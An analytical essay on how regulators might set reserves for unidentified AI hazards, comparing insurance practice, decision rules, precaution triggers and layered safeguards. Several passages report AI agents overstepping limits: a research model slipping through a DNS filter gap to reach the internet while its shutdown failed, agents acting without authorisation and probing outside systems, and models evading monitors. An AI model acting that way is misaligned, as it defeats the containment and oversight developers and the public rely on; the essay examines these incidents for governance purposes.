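The Treasury's questions are about cost. An insurer can estimate the value of the buildings within a few hundred metres of a street corner without judging whether terrorists will ever attack it. The exercise is therefore good evidence that professionals can price the consequences of an event nobody has seen, but it does not test whether they can estimate the event's probability, which a risk budget requires.

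### Adding the probabilities

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose asking underwriters to estimate the frequency and cost of each imagined AI catastrophe. The agency that wrote the scenario would combine these estimates with those for events that have already occurred, publish the result and write another scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars.

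The most useful scenarios include a point where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. Officials can use them to see where to intervene, for instance by watching for suspicious requests to AI models, even if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues call the combined figure the process-knowable risk estimate. It is the sum of λ × ξ over all observed and imagined types of catastrophe, where λ is a type's yearly frequency and ξ is its average cost. In an invented example, one observed type happens once every ten years and costs $2 billion, and one imagined type has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $500 billion. The observed type contributes $200 million a year and the imagined type $500 million, for a total of $700 million a year.

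The paper proves that an analyst who does not speculate will report too little. If the analyst has a probability π of thinking of an imagined catastrophe anyway, the average error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

With π at 40%, this comes to −0.6 × $500 million, so the analyst's figure is $300 million too low on average. Such an analyst will also underestimate how much losses can vary. In the invented example, counting only the observed type gives a standard deviation of yearly losses of about $0.6 billion, and including the imagined type raises it to about $16 billion. A further result is that speculation helps most in the early rounds and when other analysts are slow to think of the scenarios themselves.

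These proofs show less than they seem to, because they measure the analyst's error against the process-knowable estimate, not the true risk. Leaving positive terms out of a sum always makes it smaller. The model allows for noise in the underwriters' cost estimates but assumes the errors average out to zero. If the underwriters exaggerate, speculation can make the total worse. Carpenter and colleagues show that a single exaggerated scenario is most likely to push the total over a regulator's limit in the early rounds. Their safeguard is to keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the people judging a story have no stake in it.

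The detail that makes it possible to estimate a scenario's cost also makes its probability harder to judge. The chance that terrorists will bomb a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is practically zero. A regulator needs the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, and underwriters may disagree about which attacks count as similar. Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. Tversky and Kahneman found that people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause.

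### The scenarios nobody has written

The procedure never measures how much risk remains unimagined, however many scenarios the agency writes. Carpenter and colleagues leave this risk out of their estimate and treat it as given. They reason that it is irrelevant to a comparison between analysts, since neither kind of analyst can detect it. But a reserve for unknown hazards would have to cover it.

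The gap also affects the paper's rule for when to stop, which is that an agency should keep writing scenarios as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. That value depends on how bad the next unimagined catastrophe is likely to be, so the agency cannot apply the rule without estimating the risk that remains. The paper also warns, in a footnote, that while a naive analyst might assume this risk is very large, people who have speculated may become overconfident and underestimate it. A regulator who cut the reserve after every round of speculation could make this mistake.

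Comparing scenario lists from two separate teams could give a rough idea of how many scenarios both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If two teams each wrote 50 scenarios and 40 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63, of which the teams had found 60. If only 10 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 250, with 160 still to find. But the calculation assumes that the teams think independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to imagine. Teams with the same training will miss the same scenarios, and their lists will overlap too much, which makes the number missed look smaller than it is. The result is also a count of scenarios, not a probability. Little overlap would be a good reason not to cut the reserve, but a lot of overlap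 would be only a weak reason to cut it.

Unlike floods or asbestos, an AI model trying to cause harm might favour methods that people had not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. If they are right about how such a model might behave, the risk from unimagined methods could stay the same or even grow as the list of scenarios gets longer.

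### A federal exercise for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the US government run a version of the terrorism exercise for AI. They wrote after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called in leading banks to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. AI companies and research institutes already run war games of imaginary crises, but these do not produce systematic estimates of total losses. Insurers have the actuaries to make such estimates, and the government could collect them from nearly the whole industry because it can compel insurers to take part.

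They accept that an AI catastrophe could be global or could set off others, so the exercise might have to grow far beyond its present form. Their main reply is that the damage would often resemble damage insurers already study. For example, a power failure costs a hospital about the same whether or not AI caused it. This argument is convincing for costs but helps little with estimating frequency, because the probability of a power failure may depend heavily on what AI can do.

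They also point out that terrorism insurance looked unworkable in late 2001 and is now a thriving business. That success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government agreed to pay for most of the extreme losses, so insurers could sell cover without knowing how likely the worst attacks were. The hope that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears about AI depends on their judging how likely each scenario is, which the terrorism exercise does not require.

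An AI version still seems worth trying for a few million dollars a year. It would lengthen the list of known hazards and improve the estimates of their costs. Officials could also ask about probability and see how widely the answers varied. But a regulator could not use it to work out how much to hold back for hazards that nobody had described.

### Would the insurers' methods work for AI?

Insurers get far more feedback than an AI regulator can, because they compare their provisions with actual claims every year. A single insurer will seldom see a 1-in-200-year event, but a hundred insurers with unrelated business would together see about one every two years. In practice, their businesses are related. Asbestos claims, for example, reached many insurers at once. The evidence therefore still comes, but in clusters. Kirk and Krvavych blame events missing from the data for most past failures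 to set aside enough money, including those at Lloyd's in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

A reserve of 1 in 50,000 a year would get almost no such test. If a hundred developers each ran one system with that level of unknown risk, an unlisted hazard would cause a catastrophe once every 500 years on average. If the true risk were ten times higher, the average would be once every 50 years, and a regulator could still go through a whole career without learning which figure was right.

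The truncated-distribution method would not suit a risk budget even if AI had a long record of losses. The insurer is estimating an expected cost, and assumes that 0.5% of outcomes lie beyond its records. A risk budget limits probability, so the regulator would have to assume the figure she was trying to calculate. The method also treats an unseen event as a larger version of events already seen. A curve fitted to small AI incidents, such as leaked data or bad medical advice, would give no information about whether a model could help start a pandemic.

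She cannot copy the insurers' 3 to 5% either. As a share of a risk budget, it would give a reserve of roughly 3 to 5%, well below 20%. NASA's typical margin for a new and complex system adds 400% to the known risk, about a hundred times as much. The insurers' figure measures cost and NASA's measures probability, but the gap also reflects how much experience each industry has. Most insurance covers familiar activities such as driving and owning a house, whereas an AI developer trying something new is more like engineers building a new rocket.

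Unlike the public, insurers can also refuse a risk they don't understand or cap what they will pay. When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, its exposure falls to zero, but the customer and everyone else are still exposed. A low figure in an insurer's accounts may therefore mean only that somebody else is carrying the risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to help the United States build a market for AI insurance.

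### What would count as a justification?

Insurers' standards of explanation are easier to apply to an AI reserve than their numbers. The British rule requires an insurer to give reasons for its uplift that somebody else can examine, but not to prove that the uplift is correct, which would be impossible. For an AI reserve, that would mean a stated method and assumptions, review by outsiders, and a fixed schedule for revision.

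A developer who wrote "we hold back 20%, in line with industry practice" would fail at once. A developer who derived the 20% from NASA's margin ratio of 4, by attributing a quarter of the extra risk to unknown hazards, would at least have stated a method. A reviewer could then ask why AI should resemble the space shuttle and where the quarter came from. The developer currently has no good answer to the second question. An honest developer would admit that and show that the reserve would be 8% if the fraction were a tenth and 40% if it were a half.

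The reviewers should not depend on the developer for their information. In the terrorism exercise, the Treasury writes the scenario and compares the results with figures from state insurance regulators. The British regulator expects tests of a purchased model to fit the insurer's own risks, and does not let the insurer rely on the seller's general tests. An AI developer could likewise ask outsiders to search for hazards missing from its list before settling on a reserve, and report what they found.

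Revision matters more for AI than for insurance because AI systems change faster. The Treasury has used a new scenario every year since at least 2020. A regulator could review AI reserves on a similar timetable, and after any incident that surprised assessors, such as when OpenAI's research model found a way out of its sandbox in July 2026. The regulator should say in advance what would raise or lower the figure. Otherwise, a developer could treat every year without an incident as a reason to cut it.

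The British insurance regulator wants each firm to justify its uplift from its own risks. A uniform 20% for AI developers would fail that test if anyone presented it as an estimate for every company. But an insurer that sets aside too little will probably have to face the claims eventually, while an AI developer could keep too small a reserve for decades without anyone noticing. An AI regulator therefore has a better reason than an insurance regulator to set a minimum, explain that it is a convention, and let developers argue only for a larger reserve.

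Because Lloyd's described its method and suggested a cut-off, Krvavych could later show that the market's 3 to 5% was inconsistent with the 1-in-200 assumption. Good documentation would not, however, have made Kirk's first guess better informed.

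## Can precaution work without a number?

No figure from another industry transfers well to AI, so a regulator might prefer a form of precaution that needs no figure. To compare the options fairly, the regulator should hold each alternative to the same standards that people apply to the reserve. An alternative should offer some protection against hazards nobody has identified, and it should not depend on a hidden arbitrary number.

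### Choosing by the worst case

Decision theorists have two well-known rules for choosing when nobody can give probabilities. Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, she picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances.

Suppose a decision-maker must either release or delay an AI system that may carry a hazard nobody has identified. In invented units, releasing the system is worth 100 if it is harmless and −60 if it is hazardous, and delaying it is worth 0 either way.

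| Decision | Hazard absent | Hazard present | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

She would delay under maximin, because 0 is better than −60. She would release under minimax regret, because releasing a hazardous system would leave her 60 worse off than delaying it, whereas delaying a harmless one would mean giving up 100.

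Neither calculation uses a probability, but each leads to the decision that certain probabilities would. With two options and two circumstances, minimax regret always chooses the option with the higher average payoff, treating the circumstances as equally likely. Here release averages +20 and delay averages 0, so it chooses release. Maximin chooses delay, which has the higher average only if the chance of a hazard is above 62.5%, so a regulator using maximin acts as if the chance were at least that high.

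For a real catastrophe, the loss might be 10,000 times the benefit. She would then delay under both rules, even if the probability of the hazard was 1 in a billion. Comparing averages would favour delay only if that probability was above about 1 in 10,000.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. He allows four exceptions: when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable; when they are highly improbable but so bad that preventing them is still worthwhile on average; when the probabilities have "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones; and when regulators face Knightian uncertainty and have no probabilities.

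A regulator needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to know whether any of the first three exceptions applies. Without one, the regulator can rely only on the exception for Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein is cautious about that exception because he finds the rule hard to defend if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. In *Knightian uncertainty*, he insists that such uncertainty is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and mentions AI as a possible case.

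His conditions favour precautions that sacrifice little. Cutting a training run off from the internet has some drawbacks for a developer but preserves most of the benefit, so a regulator could require it without estimating the danger. An indefinite ban on release would sacrifice much more, so the regulator would have to argue that the danger was large enough to justify it.

### Which outcomes count as possible?

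Both rules depend heavily on the list of outcomes. The next table adds possibilities to the example without changing any of the original values. In the last row, the released system would be worth 100 and would prevent an epidemic, while delay would let the epidemic happen.

| Possibilities on the list | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard, or a hazard costing 60 | Delay | Release |
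| No hazard, or a hazard costing 60 or 200 | Delay | Delay |
| No hazard, a hazard costing 60, or an epidemic costing 80 that only the system would prevent | Release | Release |

A developer who wanted to release an AI system could therefore think up epidemics, and an opponent could think up worse hazards. Neither would have to say how likely these events were. A rule that allows this is at least as easy to manipulate as a reserve that depends on the number of hazards listed.

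Minimax regret also depends on which options the regulator considers. Suppose she could also spend heavily on emergency defences, which would be worth +60 if the hazard is real and −100 if it is not. Her largest regret from choosing them would be 200, so she would not choose them. But they would be the best choice if the hazard is real, which would raise her largest regret from release from 60 to 120. Her largest regret from delay would still be 100, so she would switch from release to delay because of an option she would not choose.

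The example also gives the unknown hazard a cost of 60, a figure nobody could know. In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein sets aside cases of ignorance, in which people do not know the kinds or magnitudes of harm they face. Most hazards that nobody has identified are cases of this kind.

A regulator could assume that an unknown hazard would lead to the worst outcome she can imagine, such as human extinction. But delay could conceivably lead to extinction too, for instance if the system would have helped prevent some other disaster. The two worst cases would then be equally bad, and maximin would not help her choose. To get an answer, she would have to dismiss one of the routes to extinction as too far-fetched, which is a judgement about probability even if she never writes down a figure.

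The precautionary principle is less formal. In a well-known version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, gives an example of the opposite approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss possible terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because nobody could quantify the risk. In practice, this treats an unquantified hazard as zero.

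The Rio version of the precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much a regulator should do. Stronger versions require developers to prove that a technology is safe. Nobody can prove the absence of a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a regulator who applied this requirement literally would never approve anything. Sunstein has long objected that such versions also rule out delay, because delay has dangers of its own.

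### How a precaution trigger works

A precaution trigger is an observable event, described in advance, that requires a developer to stop, restrict or reassess. The developer only has to know whether the event has happened, not how likely a catastrophe is.

The idea spread through AI policy in 2024. At a summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) then described the general form of such promises. As Karnofsky (2024) put it that December, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment if necessary.

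In 2024, these if-then commitments concerned future models. According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had met one such condition, the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But an if-then commitment of this kind covers only a capability that somebody has already named, so a trigger that could catch an unknown hazard has to be broader.

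The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes two broader kinds of event that can prompt testing or reassessment. Companies must choose "trigger points" for extra, lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can be dates, amounts of computing power, stages of development, or moments when the model gets new users or tools. The tests take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Code also lists near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, as possible grounds for reassessment. A near miss counts even if nobody predicted it or it involved another company's similar model.

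The event then creates a duty to act. Poor results in a light test can lead to a full assessment. If a near miss seriously undermines the company's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the company must carry out a full assessment and update its report to the EU's AI Office. If it no longer finds the risks acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The company decides whether its reasons still hold. Under the arrangement the Code presumes to be adequate, executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks, and another executive with no such role monitors them. Someone inside the company therefore has a reason to object, but the arrangement gives no outsider the power to stop work.

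Before it resumes, the company must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment, starting with the search for hazards. Repeating the assessment is the most useful part of the procedure for dealing with unknown hazards, because the company can then add an unexpected hazard to the list and set a limit for it.

### What happened in September 2026

OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is one of the clearest tests of a trigger so far. A research model was training on a search task with an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system (DNS), which converts web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot through that gap.

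IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had attacked the system again.

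The trigger was internet access by any means, so it worked on a route that OpenAI had not blocked. A company that watched only for known ways out of a sandbox might have missed it. Safety cases could therefore be a good source of triggers. A developer can list the assumptions its safety argument depends on and stop when one fails, even if it did not predict how that would happen.

The response was slower than the detection. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that rules OpenAI announced in August required monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September the alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for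 another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

The wider pause took longer still. OpenAI says it began on 20 September, but Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company decided to halt development on the 25th, hours after it disclosed other incidents from the summer.

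OpenAI has since changed the procedure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a system that automatically pauses work if a model reaches the internet and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output from the most advanced research models also stops if the system becomes unavailable, so a broken shutdown mechanism would now cause a pause instead of preventing one.

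### What triggers need

A trigger protects people only if a warning comes before the catastrophe. Many disasters have precursors, and a faulty model deployed in a chatbot today is a fairly harmless warning about one that might be used in a power grid. But chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer for decades without an incident that would have made a manufacturer stop. If an AI hazard built up slowly, or first appeared at full strength, a developer could follow every trigger perfectly and still cause a catastrophe.

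Somebody must also be able to see the warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited use, when staff gave a model long tasks, and that earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. This is a good example of how a trigger can turn an unknown hazard into a known one, but it happened only because people were watching the model work.

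A precaution triggered by an event works only if somebody notices the event, and AI developers don't always watch closely enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents had acted without authorisation. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also miss events, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do.

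The timing of checks matters too. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. A trigger that applies only before release would have missed the September incident.

Finally, precaution requires someone willing to act, and OpenAI's record on this is better than a sceptic might expect. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. But the September pause lasted only 11 days. Nobody knows whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

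AI companies face outside pressure both to slow down and to keep going. According to Condon, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, while President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's 2025 framework lets an advisory group recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes by AI agents from testing environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. If the state succeeds, OpenAI would have less freedom to decide which safeguards to adopt.

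Companies can also move the threshold as they approach it. The essay *Retroactive if-then commitments* lists conditions for pausing that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI system appearing to deceive people or fake good behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. The argument is somewhat weak, because hindsight lets the essay choose conditions that have already come true, and the people who would have written them might have changed their minds for good reasons. But it shows why a trigger needs to be signed and dated in advance, since each warning can otherwise seem normal by the time it arrives.

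### The number inside a trigger

A trigger often hides a number in its threshold. Suppose a monitor can run at either of two settings. At the sensitive setting, it raises an alarm in 90% of dangerous training runs and 1% of harmless ones. At the less sensitive setting, it raises one in 50% of dangerous runs and 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 runs would produce these results:

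| Setting | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 999 |
| Less sensitive | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The sensitive setting catches 40 more dangerous runs but causes 899 more needless pauses, or about 22 for each extra catch. A developer who prefers it is accepting at least that many pauses to catch one more dangerous run. If only 1 run in 100,000 was dangerous, there would be about 2,250 more needless pauses for each extra catch. Choosing a setting therefore requires judging how common dangerous runs are and how much a missed warning matters, which are much the same judgements that critics call arbitrary in a reserve.

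OpenAI's August procedure required staff to establish that an alarm was false or else pause. This is better than a bare threshold because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but it doesn't specify how sure they must be. The promise to resume in September "only when we are confident" in the additional safeguards also leaves the required level of confidence unspecified.

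Defenders of triggers reasonably reply that triggers respond to evidence and a fixed reserve does not. When the research model reached the internet, the trigger stopped the work, while a 20% reserve would have stayed at 20%. The numbers in a trigger are also easier to correct. A developer can count false alarms every week and test a monitor by staging escapes, but nobody can stage an unknown catastrophe to check the 1 in 50,000 figure.

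A regulator can revise a reserve after an incident, for example by setting a trigger that makes revision mandatory. A reserve also applies before any warning. With triggers alone, a developer may use up the whole risk target on known hazards until something goes visibly wrong. The reserve is therefore implicitly zero for any hazard that gives no warning. The two methods protect against different failures, and neither can fully replace the other.

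### Safeguards that do not depend on naming the hazard

Layered safeguards reduce the chance that any single mistake becomes a catastrophe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this as stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". Some layers require less knowledge of the hazard than others. Filtering information about pathogens out of training data helps only against dangers that someone has already identified. Limits on who can use a model, or on what it can connect to, also restrict harmful actions that nobody has anticipated.

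*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies five current practices: filtering training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, controlling access, and testing before deployment. Filtering and further training mostly depend on knowing what to remove or discourage. Access control depends least on a list of hazards. Monitoring is in between, because monitors can look for unusual behaviour in general but usually work best when people specify what to look for. A developer that uses all five practices may therefore have only one or two that offer much protection against an unknown hazard.

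The arithmetic of layers looks impressive if they fail independently. Three layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 1,000 times, and a fourth would make it once in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance of something that defeats every layer at once. With three layers, the chance of total failure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

or about 1 in 91. With four layers it is about 1 in 99. The fourth layer hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

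Shared causes can be hard to spot in advance. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the ordinary power supply and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators. In OpenAI's July incident, the same software service let the agents communicate with each other and reach the internet. Among the practices in GovAI's list, testing before deployment could be a shared cause, because developers use the results to design other safeguards and decide who gets access. If the tests miss a capability, several layers may be too weak. A model that could recognise and evade one monitor might also evade others that work similarly.

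The September incident ended better. The network restriction and automatic shutdown both failed, but monitoring worked and OpenAI eventually stopped the run. The incident shows why redundant safeguards are useful. Since two of them failed in the same incident, it is also a reason to be wary of multiplying small failure rates together, which assumes that the failures are independent.

Layers of safeguards reduce unknown risk directly, whereas a reserve only tightens the limits on known hazards. Those tighter limits may reduce some unknown risk indirectly if developers respond with broad safeguards. But a regulator still has to decide how many layers are enough. To justify requiring three rather than four, she needs some idea of how much risk remains and how much is acceptable.

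### Rough figures behind observable limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm, but they depend on highly unreliable estimates. Capability thresholds are easier to test. Under the proposal, a company would define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

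The second step requires a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm. In the invented budget, biological misuse has a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year. Suppose assessors think that an AI model able to guide a novice through certain laboratory work would raise the risk to 1 in 10,000 if it had no safeguards. The safeguards would then have to prevent at least 80% of that risk. The company could require any model that passes a test of that laboratory work to have safeguards that meet the 80% standard before release. Staff would then look mainly at the test and the safeguards, without recalculating the chance of a catastrophe for each decision.

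The rough figure still matters, but the company uses it earlier and more openly, when choosing its test and standard. Outsiders can ask why it chose them and trace the answer to a stated level of acceptable risk. Koessler and her co-authors argue that this would help align companies' decisions with society's concerns and make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its own results. It could also avoid fixing particular safety measures too early, because a developer could change its safeguards as long as the risk stayed within the limit. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds similarly to work out which safety measures are adequate.

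They acknowledge that a company with a numerical limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and that choosing the limit means weighing possible harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them automatically. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to define the thresholds. If estimates become more reliable, thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions.

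Later rules have adopted the part of the proposal about capabilities more fully than the part about risk. Risk estimates are an optional part of the tiers in the EU Code, even though Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied in 2025 had taken the first step.

Researchers have since disagreed about how ready the second step is. Jackson and colleagues think Bayesian networks could support it for cyber risk, whereas *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats it as unsolved. OpenAI cites the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability as a reason for caution. AISI plans to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not intend to impose requirements itself.

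The compromise is particularly weak on unknown hazards because assessors can set capability thresholds only for the routes to harm they have thought of. A regulator could address this in the first step by holding back part of the risk target, which would tighten every threshold derived from it. In the biological example, the requirement that safeguards prevent 80% of the risk already assumes a 20% reserve. Without that reserve, the limit would be 1 in 40,000 and safeguards would need to prevent only 75% of the risk. She could also add triggers that are not tied to a particular hazard, such as the failure of an assumption in the safety case. She would then need a number for the reserve, but staff could make most daily decisions by watching for events and testing capabilities.

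## When would the size of the reserve change a decision?

For many systems, the size of the reserve would not change a regulator's decision. But suppose the target is 1 in 10,000 a year and a developer estimates its system's known hazards at half of that, 1 in 20,000. The system passes with no reserve or with a 20% reserve, which limits known hazards to 1 in 12,500. It fails with an 80% reserve, the share implied by NASA's typical margin ratio, which lowers the limit to 1 in 50,000.

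Which decision is right depends on the true risk from unknown hazards. The table assumes that the known-hazard estimate is accurate.

| True unknown risk per year | True total risk | Meets the target? | No reserve | 20% reserve | 80% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 16,700 | Yes | Rightly released | Rightly released | Wrongly refused |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 6,700 | No | Wrongly released | Wrongly released | Rightly refused |
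| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 950 | No | Wrongly released | Wrongly released | Rightly refused |

The decision about this system changes only at a reserve of 50%, so the regulator doesn't have to choose between 0% and 20%. The regulator only has to judge whether unknown hazards add more or less than 1 in 20,000 a year, which is still hard but easier than finding the right percentage.

### When the size is irrelevant

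If the risk from known hazards already exceeds the target, the system fails even without a reserve, and adding one only makes it fail by more. A developer that estimates its known-hazard risk at 1 in 5,000 has to reduce that risk before anyone needs to discuss unknown hazards.

If unknown hazards alone exceed the target, no reserve can make the system compliant. In the bottom row of the table, removing every known hazard would still leave a total risk of 1 in 1,000. An 80% reserve blocks this system at its current total risk of 1 in 950, but would allow it once the developer reduced the risk from known hazards to 1 in 50,000. The total risk would then be about 1 in 980, still ten times the target.

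The regulator cannot observe the unknown risk, so she has to ask whether she has good grounds to think it is below the target. If she doesn't, she should find that the developer cannot show compliance. She might still allow a small trial with precaution triggers, but she should not describe it as meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The size of the reserve can change the decision only when known and unknown hazards are each below the target. Even then, raising the reserve from zero to 20% changes the decision only for systems with known hazards between 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 10,000. Raising it from 20% to 80% changes the decision for a much wider range, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12,500. More systems may fall near a limit than chance would suggest, because some developers may treat the limit as the amount of risk they are allowed to take.

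### Where expert opinion falls

Some prominent researchers put the danger from AI so far above 1 in 10,000 a year that the size of a reserve would hardly matter. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He says he is "not claiming precision" and that the figure reflects fundamental disagreements he does not expect anyone to resolve in time. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

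Panels of forecasters give lower figures. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate as 2% by 2050.

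The next table spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers, with the panel's period starting in mid-2026. Irving gives a period of two to ten years for the decisions that will settle the outcome but no period for the deaths, so his row shows two possibilities.

| Judgement | Probability | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Irving, if spread over ten years | 50% | 1 in 15 |
| Irving, if spread over a century | 50% | 1 in 145 |
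| Hubinger | Above 10% in a decade | Above 1 in 95 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 5% by 2050 | 1 in 480 |
| Expert panel, overall | 2% by 2050 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 1% by 2050 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 5,600 |

Even the lowest of these is nearly twice the target, and it may be too low because it assumes slow progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it by more. This is a good reason not to rely on the bottom two rows, although people who misjudge the speed of progress may still judge its dangers correctly.

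Others reject such figures or decline to give one. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who has given 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are guessing. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks one of the main arguments for high estimates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The argument needs a strong version of the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to seek power, and Thorstad finds that none of the claim's leading defences establishes a version that strong. If he is right, a regulator could lower her estimate for loss of control but would learn little about hazards missing from the list.

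In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position, but he points out that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, if the catastrophe is extinction, a target of 1 in 10,000 a year allows more than 800,000 expected deaths a year.

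All these figures are personal judgements about known and unknown hazards together, so nobody can derive a reserve from them. Irving and Hubinger are mainly worried about superintelligent AI, which is already in the budget under loss of control, so subtracting a developer's known-hazard estimate from Irving's 50% would wrongly attribute nearly all the disagreement to unknown hazards. If Irving and Hubinger are right about a particular system, its known hazards exceed the target and the reserve is irrelevant.

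These estimates may not apply to the system under review, however. The British radio station Gaydio reports that Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", so his 10% doesn't contradict a developer's estimate of 1 in 20,000 for a model it wants to release this year. The panel's figures also cover every AI system in the world, while the invented target applies to one. Ten systems that each just met that target would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, slightly more than the panel's overall estimate.

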